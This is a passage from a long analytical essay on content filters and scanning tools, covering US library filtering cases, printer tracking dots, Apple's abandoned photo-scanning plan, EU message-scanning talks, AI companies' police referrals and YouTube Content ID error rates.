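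The judges thought even these figures understated how often the filters blocked sites wrongly. People who knew about the filter might have avoided borderline sites, and Finnell had judged each block by the company's own categories, which were much broader than the law's. The judges also rejected his estimate that the Westerville filter let through only 0.6% of what it should have stopped. He had divided the number of sites it missed by the number it let through, nearly all of which were harmless. In the judges' example, a filter misses two of the 10 pornographic sites in a log of 1,010 sites. Finnell's method gives a rate of 0.2%, but the filter has missed 20% of the pornographic sites.

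Benjamin Edelman, a Harvard student who testified for the libraries, ran more than 500,000 web addresses through four leading filters, mostly from directory categories unrelated to sex. He found 6,777 that at least one filter blocked, including the sites of a Christian orphanage in Honduras and a Buddhist nun. All four blocked a site about bad breath. Edelman published his list in October 2001, and an employee of the company behind Cyber Patrol, one of the four filters, visited it. By early 2002 Cyber Patrol had unblocked about 93% of the listed pages it had blocked, so the company could evidently correct its mistakes quickly once an outsider had found them.

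In May 2002 the judges struck down the filtering requirement for libraries. They held that public libraries opened a forum for speech when they offered internet access, so a library could block lawful speech only if it had a compelling reason and no less restrictive way to achieve its aim. Libraries had several less restrictive options, such as privacy screens, optional filters and parental consent.

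The override didn't save the law, because many people would not use it. Emmalyn Rood, who had researched her sexual identity on a library computer at 13, testified that she would not have asked a librarian to turn off a filter for that. Mark Brown, who had looked up breast surgery for his mother, said he would have been too embarrassed to ask. Libraries that unblocked sites on request received few requests compared with the number of wrongly blocked sites. Tacoma's library let users ask anonymously by email, but an answer could take several days, and many libraries limited people to an hour or less online per day.

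### How the override saved the law

The Supreme Court reversed this decision by six votes to three in June 2003, but the six did not agree on a reason. Chief Justice Rehnquist, writing for himself and three others, argued that libraries have always declined to buy pornographic books and that blocking pornography online is no different. Since a library can't review every page on the web, he thought it could reasonably exclude whole categories. He also held that Congress could decline to pay for unfiltered access, which libraries remained free to offer with their own money.

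Rehnquist did not deny that filters overblock. He wrote that any constitutional difficulty was "dispelled by the ease with which patrons may have the filtering software disabled". The government's lawyer had assured the Court that an adult could ask for the filter to be disabled without giving a reason. As for people like Rood and Brown, Rehnquist wrote that the Constitution doesn't guarantee access to information in a library "without any risk of embarrassment".

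Four votes were not a majority. Justices Kennedy and Breyer supplied two more, and both relied heavily on the override. Kennedy wrote that if a librarian would unblock a site or disable the filter for an adult "without significant delay, there is little to this case". He added that if a library could not or would not do so, its users could bring a new case about that library. Breyer concluded that the harm to speech was not out of proportion to the aim of protecting children, because asking a librarian to lift a block was no more burdensome than requesting a book from closed stacks or another library, and nobody had shown him a clearly better alternative to filters.

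Justice Stevens, dissenting, objected that people can't sensibly ask for a page when they don't know what is on it. He compared the blocked sites to books in unmarked, locked rooms. Readers could see from the notice on the screen that they had been refused a page, but not what the page contained.

Justice Souter, joined by Justice Ginsburg, would have upheld the law if adults could get an unblocked terminal simply by asking. But the Act provided only that a library "may" unblock, and the agency in charge of the discounts had declined to say when libraries should. Souter also rejected Rehnquist's comparison with choosing books, because a library saves no money or shelf space by blocking a site it can already access. He likened filtering to buying an encyclopedia and cutting out pages.

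Souter seems to have had the stronger argument about the Act's text. The law survived because the government's lawyer had promised an override that the Act did not require. The trial evidence also suggests that the override worked less well than the majority supposed, since a library could grant every request and still leave most wrongful blocks in place.

A year later, in *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), the Court treated filters as the less restrictive option. The Child Online Protection Act of 1998 threatened commercial website owners with fines and up to six months in prison if they let minors see material harmful to them. Sites could protect themselves by checking visitors' ages, for example with a credit card. Kennedy, writing for a majority of five, kept the law suspended because the government had not shown that filters at home would work less well. Filters let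 parents restrict what their children saw while other adults read what they liked without identifying themselves, and they also worked on foreign sites. Kennedy conceded that filters block some harmless material and miss some harmful material. Breyer dissented, arguing that filters were already available and that Congress had acted because they weren't enough.

The two decisions are easier to reconcile if the main question is who can turn the filter off. An adult at home can do it alone, but an adult in a library has to ask a librarian, and the 2003 decision left it unclear what the librarian must then do.

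### Libraries that would not switch the filter off

The North Central Regional Library in Washington State soon tested this. It had 28 branches, according to the Washington Secretary of State's *Court OKs library Internet filters*. The library refused to disable its filter for adults, though it would consider unblocking particular sites. In 2006 the state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued on behalf of four plaintiffs in *Bradburn v. North Central Regional Library*. The ACLU of Washington's *A FAQ on Library Filtering Policies in Washington State* (2012) says the filter had made it harder for adults to research school assignments and find businesses.

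The federal court first asked the state's highest court whether the policy violated the state constitution. The Washington Supreme Court held that a library could filter for everyone, including adults, within some limits. American Libraries' *Ruling* (2010) reports that the vote was six to three and that Chief Justice Barbara Madsen, like Rehnquist, compared filtering with a library's choice of what to collect. This decision settled only the state question, and in April 2012 the federal court ruled that unblocking particular sites at an adult's request satisfied the law.

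Kennedy had mentioned unblocking a site and disabling the filter as alternatives, so the ruling is compatible with his opinion. But unblocking individual sites is a much weaker override than the one the government's lawyer had described in 2003. With the filter off, an adult can follow any link for the rest of the session instead of needing a librarian's approval for each blocked site. After the ruling, the ACLU of Washington pointed out that many other libraries used no filter or let people disable it with a mouse click. It also acknowledged that North Central had narrowed what it blocked, so the lawsuit may have helped the library's users even though the plaintiffs lost.

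Paul Resnick, who co-wrote the JAMA study, attached it to a declaration he gave in support of the library. The finding that mild settings block few health sites presumably suited the library, but someone challenging a strict setting could use the same study just as well.

### A filter that took sides

In *PFLAG v. Camdenton R-III School District* (2012), PFLAG, an organisation for gay people and their families, and the other plaintiffs objected that a Missouri school district's web filter blocked websites based on their opinions about gay people. The filter put many supportive websites in a category called "sexuality", which it blocked, and hostile ones under "religion", which pupils could open.

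In February 2012 a federal judge ordered the district to stop using the filter in this way while the case continued. She found that the filtering probably violated the First Amendment, because a school may not favour one side of a subject by blocking the other. The district answered that pupils could ask for a site to be unblocked, but the judge thought the wait and the stigma might deter them, a concern that Rehnquist had dismissed for library users. The district had bought the list from a supplier that sorted the sites, but it had kept the filter after hearing complaints about the bias. A public body that buys a filter can therefore be responsible for the supplier's categories.

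All these cases depended on constitutional limits on government, which bind public libraries and state schools but generally not a private company that filters its own product. A court can review a law that orders a company to filter, or one that threatens publishers with prison, as Congress's 1998 law did. European courts have since reviewed orders and laws that would make internet companies filter uploads. But the American library cases give a company's customers no right to an override. Jason Sheldon, the designer Photoshop blocked despite his written permission from the Bank of England, could not have used those cases against Adobe.

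## Printers and phones that identify the user, 2004 to 2026

Some tools do what the user asks but record or report who asked. Colour laser printers add a code to each page that identifies the machine. In 2021 Apple planned to let iPhone owners store any photo but report those who had stored enough known images of child sexual abuse. When a library's filter blocked a page, by contrast, the reader saw a notice and could argue with the librarian.

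### Yellow dots

In November 2004 the magazine PC World reported that colour laser printers from Xerox and other companies hid a code on every page, which investigators used to trace counterfeiters. A Xerox researcher told the magazine that the company had developed the code about twenty years earlier, to calm fears that people would forge money on its colour copiers. The banknote block addresses the same fear, but a printer that marks every page doesn't need to recognise banknotes, so it isn't strictly a content-aware tool.

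The EFF asked the public for sample printouts and in October 2005 published a way to read one version of the code. Its *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide* describes a grid of dots, with 15 columns and 8 rows, that Xerox DocuColor machines repeat across every colour page. The dots are tiny and yellow, so people rarely notice them on white paper, but they look black under blue light.

Each column stands for a number. The seven lower rows are worth 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the reader adds up the rows that contain a dot. For the number 65, the printer puts dots in the rows for 64 and 1. To help readers catch errors, it also adds a dot in the top row if the column would otherwise have an even number of dots, so 65 gets a third. The leftmost column checks the rows in the same way. If a reader misreads a single dot, one row and one column will have an even count, and the mistake is where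 they cross. Four neighbouring columns hold the serial number, two digits in each, so machine 00654321 has the values 00, 65, 43 and 21. Other columns give the date and time of printing.

The researchers worked this out partly by printing the same page repeatedly on one machine. Seth Schoen of the EFF noticed that the right-hand part of the grid stayed the same while other parts changed gradually, according to Tom's Hardware's *Electronic Frontier Foundation decodes printer tracking dots*. The constant part encoded the printer's serial number, and the changing part encoded the time. The code doesn't contain anybody's name, so an investigator still has to find out who bought the printer or who was using it at that minute.

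Released government files reveal less about the dots than about the banknote block in Photoshop. The EFF wrote only that some of the documents it had obtained suggested a secret agreement between governments and all the major makers of colour laser printers. This inference does not establish what the manufacturers promised or what they got in return.

In 2018 Timo Richter, Stephan Escher and two colleagues at the Technical University of Dresden published *Forensic Analysis and Anonymisation of Printed Documents*. They examined pages from 106 printer models by 18 manufacturers and found four coding schemes. They also released a free program that reads the yellow dots and can make them useless by printing more dots over them. Printers were still adding the code thirteen years after the EFF published its guide.

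The dots became briefly famous in June 2017, when the news site The Intercept published a scan of a secret US intelligence report and the FBI arrested Reality Winner, a contractor, for leaking it. The security researcher Rob Graham found the dots in the scan and decoded them with the EFF's tool. The EFF wrote at the time that the dots "could have played a role" in the arrest. The FBI's affidavit doesn't mention them, though they may still have helped investigators. According to the affidavit, six people had printed the report, and only Winner had emailed The Intercept from her work computer, which would have been enough to identify her.

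### How Apple's plan worked

When Apple announced its plan to search for images of child sexual abuse in August 2021, Facebook, Google and others were already searching their servers for them. US law requires a company that finds such an image to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which works with the police. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) argues that the company could help in the same way while learning much less about its customers. A company that searches its servers has to be able to look at everyone's photos. Apple proposed to check photos on the phone against known abuse images and to learn only about people who had a collection of them.

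Apple (2021) described the system in a security review published the same month. NCMEC and similar organisations would supply hashes, the short codes used in fingerprint matching, and Apple would keep only those that at least two organisations under different governments had submitted. Before a photo went to iCloud Photos, Apple's online storage, the phone would calculate its hash with NeuralHash, a method that gives the same result for a slightly cropped or black-and-white copy. The phone would compare this hash with an encrypted copy of the list and upload the photo along with an encrypted "safety voucher" containing the result. Neither the phone nor its owner would have access to that result.

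Apple couldn't find out either until an account had about 30 matches. Each matching photo would supply one share of a key, and Apple's servers would need enough shares to open any of the vouchers. With too few shares, they couldn't even count the matches, because the phone would mix in dummy vouchers. Above the threshold, Apple would receive a small or blurred version of each matching photo and compare it with the list again, using a second kind of hash. An employee would look at the pictures, and if they showed abuse, Apple would close the account and report the owner to NCMEC. The owner could appeal to get the account back.

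### One in a trillion

Apple promised that the chance of wrongly flagging an account would be below one in a trillion. It had compared 100 million harmless photos with NCMEC's list and found three false matches. Another 500,000 or so pornographic pictures of adults produced none. To be cautious, Apple assumed a real rate of one in a million, about 33 times worse than the test result. It also assumed a photo library bigger than any customer's, then chose a threshold that kept the risk under one in a trillion.

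Apple didn't give the size of that imaginary library, but its other figures imply one. If each photo has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, a library of *N* photos has an expected *N*/1,000,000 false matches. For one library in a trillion to have 30 or more, that expected number must be about 6, so *N* is about six million. A customer with 20,000 photos would expect 0.02 false matches and have a negligible chance of reaching 30.

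The threshold provides nearly all of this protection against false reports. Without it, even the measured rate would produce about 30 false matches in every billion photos, and each could send an innocent person's picture to a reviewer. But the threshold also means that someone with 20 known abuse images would go unreported. The system would also miss someone with thousands of new abuse images.

The calculation also assumes that false matches are independent, which may not be true. People often take a dozen nearly identical photos in a row, and if one of them matches, the others probably will too. Apple had a second hash and reviewers to catch such cases, so innocent customers depended on them more than you would expect from the one-in-a-trillion figure.

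The figure covers only accidental matches. In Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning*, the security engineer Eric Rescorla called the procedure fairly reasonable for these, but pointed out that it doesn't hold against an attacker. Someone who knows the hash of a listed image could create a harmless-looking picture with the same hash and send it to a victim. Apple's second hash would probably stop this, as long as it stayed secret.

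### Why Apple gave up

Some parents feared that Apple would report them for a photo of their baby in the bath. Gurman (2021) explained in *Apple delays launch of feature that would scan for child abuse images* that this was unlikely, because the phone would look only for copies of images on a list of known child abuse images, which wouldn't include a family's own photo.

The fear that Apple would extend the search to other material was harder to answer. The EFF argued that Apple was opening a backdoor to surveillance and censorship around the world. Apple replied that it would refuse any government's request to add other material, that outside auditors could check the list, and that every customer would get the same one. Rescorla still saw ways around these safeguards. He wrote that two governments could agree to submit each other's images, and that Apple could put every country's entries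 on a single list and sort out the matches on its servers.

Apple's critics had better grounds for their fear than the Photoshop users who had feared the same thing in 2004 and been wrong. The banknote detector can flag a political leaflet only if someone has first put the right mark on it, whereas NeuralHash can calculate a code for any picture. Whoever controls the list of codes decides what the phone looks for, and the phone's owner can't read the list.

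In *Bugs in our Pockets*, fourteen security researchers (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) objected to searching on the customer's own device. They compared it with antivirus software, which also inspects a person's files but does so to protect that person, whereas scanning for the police "acts against the user". They called this scanning bulk interception spread over everybody's phones, and expected it to make law-abiding people more cautious about what they write and store. Apple's search covered only photos on their way to its servers, and customers could avoid it by switching off iCloud Photos. But Apple had chosen that limit, and Rescorla thought it could fairly easily extend the search to every photo on the phone, since the reviewers needed only the small copies in the vouchers.

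Apple postponed the plan on 3 September 2021, about a month after announcing it. It dropped the plan in December 2022, telling Wired that children could be protected "without companies combing through personal data" (reprinted in Gizmodo). Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, explained the decision more fully in a 2023 letter to a child safety group, quoted in TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023). He wrote that scanning for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance" and asked how users could be sure that nobody had reconfigured the tool to look for political activity. In 2021, Apple had proposed audits to address that concern.

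### A father's photos for the doctor

Apple's critics had imagined an innocent parent being flagged, and in August 2022 Kashmir Hill reported such a case at Google in the New York Times. In February 2021 a father in San Francisco, whom she calls Mark, photographed a painful swelling in his toddler's groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. The doctor prescribed antibiotics. Mark's phone had copied the photos to Google's servers, and two days later Google closed his account. He lost his email, his contacts, years of family photos and his phone number, since Google was also his mobile provider.

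Google reported Mark, and the San Francisco police obtained warrants for his messages, searches and files. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. He hadn't been able to reach Mark, who had lost his phone number and email address along with his account. Mark sent Google the police report, but Google still refused to restore his account. Hill found a father in Texas with a very similar story.

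Apple's system would not have flagged Mark. Google used a classifier as well as fingerprint matching, because a classifier can find abuse that nobody has reported yet, where the child may still be in danger. But a classifier can also flag a photo that only one family has ever seen. A Google employee looked at Mark's pictures before the company reported him, but the pictures didn't show that a nurse had asked for them. Human review is a good safeguard against false matches, because a reviewer can quickly see that the two images are different. It is much weaker when the picture does show what the software detected and only the reason for taking it is innocent.

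### Lawsuits over not scanning

Apple's withdrawal pleased its privacy critics but led to lawsuits from people who wanted it to scan. In July 2026 a court dismissed one suit over Apple's failure to scan iCloud. BNN Bloomberg (2026) describes the ruling as a major win for Apple based on Section 230, the US law that largely protects online services from liability for what their users post.

West Virginia brought a separate case in February 2026, which is ongoing, and a judge has ruled that it belongs in state court. The West Virginia Attorney General's *West Virginia lawsuit against Apple for allowing child sexual abuse materials* contrasts the 267 reports that Apple made in 2023 with 1.47 million from Google and more than 30.6 million from Meta. It calls Apple's failure to use the available technology "a choice".

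The contrast shows that Apple hardly looks for abuse material, but not how much of it Apple stores. A social network on which billions of people send each other pictures will find more than a backup service would, even with identical software. The number of reports also doesn't show how many were mistaken, and Google's total includes its mistaken report about Mark. The state still has a serious point, because known abuse images are easy to match with very few errors and Apple had designed a way to do it.

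### The European dispute over message scanning

Under European privacy law, companies need a special exception to search private messages for child sexual abuse material. The exception expired on 3 April 2026. CADE Project's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse* reports that the EU then reinstated it until 3 April 2028, with a European Parliament amendment excluding end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports that Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo use the exception. From February 2027 (Alexandersson, 2026, *Chat Control 2*), they will have to publish figures on matches and false positives, which should make it easier to judge how often such searches go wrong.

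The EU has been negotiating permanent rules, known to their opponents as "chat control", since May 2022. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, writes that the first draft would have required companies to scan even encrypted messages on the user's device, much as Apple had planned to do with photos. Both the Parliament and the member states rejected that.

The remaining dispute is partly about what software should look for. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) summarises a leaked German diplomatic cable from November. At least nine governments want to let companies search for known abuse images, new ones, and adults who approach children to abuse them. Companies can find known images by matching, as Apple proposed, but they need classifiers for the other two, which carry the risk that Mark ran into. The Parliament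 would allow searches only for known material, in the messages of particular suspects, and with a judge's approval. Child protection groups reply that this would miss abuse nobody has reported yet, and Spain's representative cited more than 1,000 abuse videos that civil society organisations had found on TikTok.

In early December the talks were close to their deadline and still stuck. Reuter writes that Ireland, which chairs the member states' meetings, had proposed deleting the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary searches. The German Bar Association warned that this could bring back scanning on users' devices. In *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026), Patrick Breyer, a former member of the Parliament who campaigns against the plan, publicised an open letter from nearly 600 scientists. The negotiators next meet on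 8 December, and if they fail to agree, the temporary exception will continue until 2028.

### AI companies and the police

People tell AI assistants things they might not put in a message to a friend. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that its staff review conversations in which a ChatGPT user seems to be planning to hurt someone else, and that they may tell the police if they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm. It said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Many users objected when they learned that employees might read their chats and pass them on.

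Six months later, critics attacked OpenAI for not reporting a user to the police. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that the company had banned an account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence. Employees had discussed warning the Canadian police, but the company decided against it because it saw no imminent threat. The account's owner later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The decision looks terrible in hindsight, but when the company made it, it did not know which of the many people who write about violence would act.

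OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, objects that the company gave no baseline, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that it gave no breakdown. Without knowing how many conversations staff reviewed, or how many of the people referred police considered dangerous, nobody outside the company can tell whether it reports too many users or too few. OpenAI has promised a regular safety report from 2027.

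Anthropic has reported users too. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) counts this as one of two voluntary referrals within six weeks. The other concerned a San Francisco user who had allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. Brinsa objects that Anthropic has published no threshold for either referral. Without one, a user who is angry or writing a thriller cannot know what would lead to a report.

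OpenAI combines refusal and reporting for abuse images. In November 2026 it began showing a warning to people who try to find them through ChatGPT. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) says the company also deletes the conversation and suspends the user for 24 hours, and may close the account or inform the authorities if the person keeps trying. Someone flagged by mistake loses access for a day but, unlike Mark, gets a warning.

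The company also released a new image classifier, which it estimated would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. A flagged image would therefore be about twice as likely to show abuse (1 divided by 0.52 is about 1.9). Neither figure gives the precision, which is the share of flagged images that show abuse. The AI company fal, an early user, provided something close to it. Its reviewers confirmed 72% of the most confident flags as previously unknown abuse material. That is impressive for a classifier, but it would be alarmingly low if every flag went straight to the police.

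### Refusing and reporting compared

Some customers also saw Photoshop's banknote block as police work. Stephen Burns, who ran a Photoshop users' group in San Diego, asked companies not to put "the powers of the government" into commercial software. His request appeared in a news story that Cameron (2004) forwarded to other officials in *Adobe & the BEP*. The anger faded and Adobe kept the block, whereas Apple dropped its plan to scan customers' photos before scanning any.

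This is probably largely because a mistaken report harms the user more than a mistaken block does. Photoshop kept Jason Sheldon from opening pictures he had permission to use, but he knew at once and could look for another way to do the job. Mark found out only after Google had closed his account, and he had no way around it. Reporting also worries people whom no tool will ever flag, because they can't tell which of their private messages someone might read. A customer who never scans money has no such reason to think about the banknote block.

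A tool's visibility also matters. Printer dots can help to identify anyone who prints a colour page, yet they have survived with far less protest than Apple's plan met. Most people have never seen the dots, whereas Apple announced its plan in advance and published the technical details, which gave its opponents plenty to criticise. The reaction to Photoshop's undisclosed detector suggests that saying nothing protects a company only until somebody notices the tool.

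These tools deal with very different crimes, so the comparison is rough. A closer one is possible within Apple's announcement of August 2021, which included a second feature, Communication Safety, that also inspected pictures to protect children. It used a classifier to detect nudity in messages on a child's phone, blurred the picture, and asked whether the child really wanted to see it. In Apple's first version, a parent could choose to be alerted if a child under 13 went ahead, but the feature reported nothing to Apple or the police. Such a classifier makes more mistakes than matching against a list. Apple accepted this in its security review, because a child who opened a wrongly blurred picture would see something harmless. Apple released Communication Safety in December 2021 and, two years after the announcement, was extending it to video and turning it on by default for all children's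 accounts.

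## Copyright matching on YouTube, 2007 to 2026

YouTube's matching system, Content ID, compares uploads with a database of known works, much as Apple planned to compare photos with a list of known abuse images. Content ID made about 2.5 billion copyright claims in 2025. In most cases the copyright owner takes some or all of the advertising money. The video usually stays up, and a match doesn't lead to a police report.

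### Why YouTube built it

In March 2007 the media company Viacom sued YouTube's owner, Google, for $1 billion after the two failed to agree on a licence. YouTube was by then preparing a matching tool to protect Google from such disputes, according to Worcester Business Journal's *youtube gets media providers help foiling piracy*. *Do You See What I See?* recounts that YouTube had licensed audio matching from Audible Magic in 2006. Google described a system for video to a US court in July 2007 and released it in October. A Google spokesperson told eWEEK that copyright owners could choose from the start to track matching videos, earn money from them or block them. Viacom said it was "delighted", according to bit-tech's *YouTube rolls out anti-piracy tool*, but it still wanted damages for past infringements.

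American law didn't require a filter. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a platform is generally not liable for its users' infringements if it promptly removes a video when the copyright owner sends a valid notice, and closes the accounts of repeat infringers. Grosse Ruse-Khan (2020), in *Automated Copyright Enforcement Online*, points out that such rules can discourage a platform from checking uploads, because it may become liable for infringements it finds but leaves online. He thinks platforms invest in matching partly to avoid lawsuits, but mostly because they keep a share of the advertising money from claimed videos. In Europe, Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive has put platforms under more pressure to filter.

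### From upload to claim

Copyright owners send YouTube reference files, which are copies of their songs, films or broadcasts, along with details of who owns the rights in which country. YouTube makes a fingerprint of each file and scans uploads for matches. It can match pictures, a sound recording or a melody, so a musician's own performance of a song can match even if it copies nobody's recording. A video that has been online for years can also get a copyright claim if somebody adds a new reference file or YouTube changes its matching.

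When Content ID finds a match, it usually makes a claim automatically and does what the copyright owner chose in advance. According to YouTube's *How Content ID works*, the owner can block the video, collect statistics on its viewers, or run advertisements on it and sometimes share the proceeds with the uploader. The choice can differ by country, so a video that earns money for a record label in one country may be blocked in another.

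Few copyright owners can use Content ID directly. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports that YouTube had approved 7,626 owners, of whom 4,454 used the system that year. Those 4,454 accounted for 99.48% of all copyright actions on the site. Everyone else can request removals through a web form or use a simpler tool that searches for copies of their own videos.

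### How an uploader can contest a claim

An uploader who thinks a claim is wrong can contest it in up to three steps.

| Step | What the claimant can do | Time limit | If the claimant doesn't respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute | Release the claim or uphold it | 30 days | The claim lapses |
| Appeal | Release the claim or send a formal removal request | 7 days | The claim lapses |
| Counter notification | Show evidence of legal action | 10 US business days | The video returns |

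The claimant judges both the dispute and the appeal because, according to YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim*, the company doesn't know who has licensed what and can't determine whether a use falls under an exception to copyright. A claimant who rejects the appeal must send a formal removal request to maintain the claim. If the request is valid, YouTube takes the video down and puts a "strike" on the uploader's channel. An uploader who gets three strikes within 90 days can lose the channel and every video on it. The claimant may also send a removal request at any time, without waiting for an appeal.

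YouTube has made the procedure easier for uploaders over the years. In July 2022, after creators complained about delays, it cut the maximum length of an appeal from 30 days to seven (Tubefilter, 2022). An uploader whose video is blocked can now skip the dispute and start with the appeal. Disputed videos once earned nothing for anybody. Now YouTube holds the advertising money and pays it to whoever wins, according to its page *Monetization during Content ID disputes*. But it holds all of the money only if the uploader disputes within five days of the claim. If the uploader disputes later, the claimant keeps what the video earned before the dispute.

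### Why matching can't recognise fair use

American law lets people use copyrighted work without permission if the use is "fair". Courts consider four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, how much of it the person took, and whether the use harms the market for it. A fingerprint match helps with only the third, by measuring how much of the video matches, but the law sets no limit in seconds, and a parody may use a whole song. Content ID can't determine whether a clip illustrates a critic's argument or merely entertains. A match also doesn't show whether the uploader has paid for a licence.

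In January 2020, New York University's law school posted a video of a panel discussion in which two music experts explained how they compare songs in copyright cases. They played parts of the songs, which triggered Content ID claims on the video. Weinberg (2020), who helped contest the claims, writes that the dispute clearly explained what the video was and why it included the clips, but was rejected anyway. The law school then couldn't find out whether it could lose its whole channel if an appeal failed. According to the EFF, the claims disappeared after the school contacted YouTube through personal connections.

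The courts have done little to make claimants consider fair use. In *Lenz v. Universal*, a federal appeals court held that copyright owners must consider it before sending a removal notice, but that they meet this duty if they sincerely believe the use isn't fair, even for poor reasons. The duty also applies only to formal notices, and most Content ID claims never lead to one.

Creators therefore adapt their videos to the filter. Harry Brewis, who makes long video essays as "hbomberguy", wanted to publish a critique of the animated series *RWBY* in 2020. He uploaded drafts in 20-minute pieces. Every piece passed, but the complete video got one or two claims, and when he edited it, he got new claims. The series' owner blocked any video with a match and told people to dispute the claims. Brewis instead cut every clip to five seconds or less, which took a week and a half and cost $1,000 in legal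 fees. Todd Nathanson, who reviews pop songs, told the EFF that he understands fair use, but that in practice "it has absolutely no effect on what I do".

### What the dispute figures leave out

In 2025 Content ID made 2,502,941,368 claims, 14% more than the year before. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of them, or 0.51%, and 67.42% of the disputes ended in their favour, which reversed about 8.7 million claims, or 0.35% of the total. Appeals probably reversed some more, since uploaders won 75% of them. Only 10,698 claims reached the legal stage, and fewer than 1% of those, about a hundred at most, led to a lawsuit.

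The 0.51% figure measures how often uploaders object to claims. It is not Content ID's error rate, because some uploaders object to correct claims and others accept wrong ones. The 0.35% figure is not the error rate either.

The 0.35% figure leaves out wrong claims that nobody disputed and those where the claimant rejected a valid dispute. It also includes some correct claims, because YouTube counts a dispute as a win for the uploader if the claimant doesn't answer in time. Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* says that, for the second half of 2023, the company counted disputes about three months after the period ended, so it missed later ones.

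The omissions could be very large. Suppose that every reversed claim was wrong and that every dispute of a wrong claim succeeded. The error rate, meaning the share of all claims that are wrong, is then 0.35% divided by the share of wrong claims that uploaders dispute. That gives 0.35% if uploaders dispute every wrong claim, 3.5% if they dispute one in ten, and about 17% if they dispute one in fifty, and the published totals are equally consistent with all three.

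YouTube takes the low dispute rate as a good sign. When it published its first figures in *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* (2021), it pointed to "low levels of disputes" and described a system that balances the needs of creators, copyright owners and viewers. The EFF replied that many creators don't dispute claims because they are afraid to. A dispute could lead to a removal request, which could lead to a strike, and enough strikes could cost them the channel they earn their living from. The procedure is also confusing. The EFF mentions a music reviewer who accepts every claim, and loses most or all of the direct income from the videos, to avoid months of argument.

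Wolters Kluwer's *YouTube's Transparency Report (July 2023)*, an outside review of the figures for late 2023, came closer to YouTube's view and found that the figures did not substantiate fears of overblocking. That is true, but figures based on disputes could hardly substantiate those fears if uploaders don't dispute wrong claims. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) argues that there are probably more false positives than the disputes suggest, especially because filters can't take proper account of copyright exceptions.

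Two studies of creators' own videos support the EFF's account of why people keep quiet. *Copyright Gossip* (Kaye and Gray, 2021) analysed 144 YouTube videos about copyright. Of the 83 that gave an opinion of YouTube's enforcement, 75 were negative. In 24 videos, creators said there was no point in disputing a claim because the claimant decides the dispute. Others advised editing out the claimed material whether or not the claim was valid. *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance* (Hallinan, Reynolds and Rothenstein, 2024) studied 135 complaint videos, of which 115 concerned false claims and 85 concerned fair use.

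Neither study lets us estimate how many claims are wrong. Kaye and Gray found their videos by searching for terms such as "copyright strike", and Hallinan and her colleagues excluded videos that didn't complain, so contented users had little chance of appearing. But the studies do show that some creators who believe a claim is wrong choose not to dispute it. So *q* is below one, and YouTube can't assume that creators who don't dispute a claim agree with it.

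### Measurements from outside

A better estimate would not rely on uploaders to object. Gray and Suzor (2020) took a random sample of 76.7 million YouTube videos and trained a classifier to pick out full films, video game footage, sport, and instructions for bypassing copy protection. They then checked about 13 million videos to see which had disappeared and what reason YouTube gave. Users had removed most of the missing videos themselves. Closed accounts were the next most common reason, followed by Content ID blocks, and formal DMCA removals were the rarest.

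The rates varied greatly with the subject. Videos of films and sport often disappeared, but game footage seldom did, and when it did, the claim usually came from the owner of music in it. Game publishers probably tolerate such footage because it advertises their games. The study therefore found that an automated system still involves a lot of human choice. Content ID finds the match, but the copyright owner decides whether to act on it. The study didn't test whether the blocks were correct, and its count of missing videos leaves out claims that only redirect a video's revenue.

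Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert tested Content ID's accuracy in *Out of Tune?*. They uploaded several thousand videos in private mode, knowing in advance which ones it should flag. They report rates of 45% for both over-enforcement (flagging videos it shouldn't have) and under-enforcement (missing videos it should have flagged). Content ID protected the works of major record labels better than those of independent ones, and it didn't account for differences in copyright between countries.

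These rates can't be compared directly with 0.35%, because the 45% comes from how Content ID treated the researchers' test videos, whereas 0.35% is a share of all the claims it made. A test designed to find errors will include more difficult cases than ordinary uploads do, so the result doesn't mean that 45% of YouTube's 2.5 billion claims are wrong. Still, the audit makes it very hard to believe that the true error rate is as low as the dispute figures suggest.

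Bechtold and his colleagues found that the matching technology was advanced. They blame the over-enforcement on "copyright trolls" and attribute the imbalances mainly to YouTube's rules about who may use the system. A fingerprint can match perfectly and still produce a wrong claim if the person who supplied the reference file doesn't own the work. Apple tried to prevent this by accepting only hashes that two organisations had submitted, but a record company is often the only organisation with a copy of its new song.

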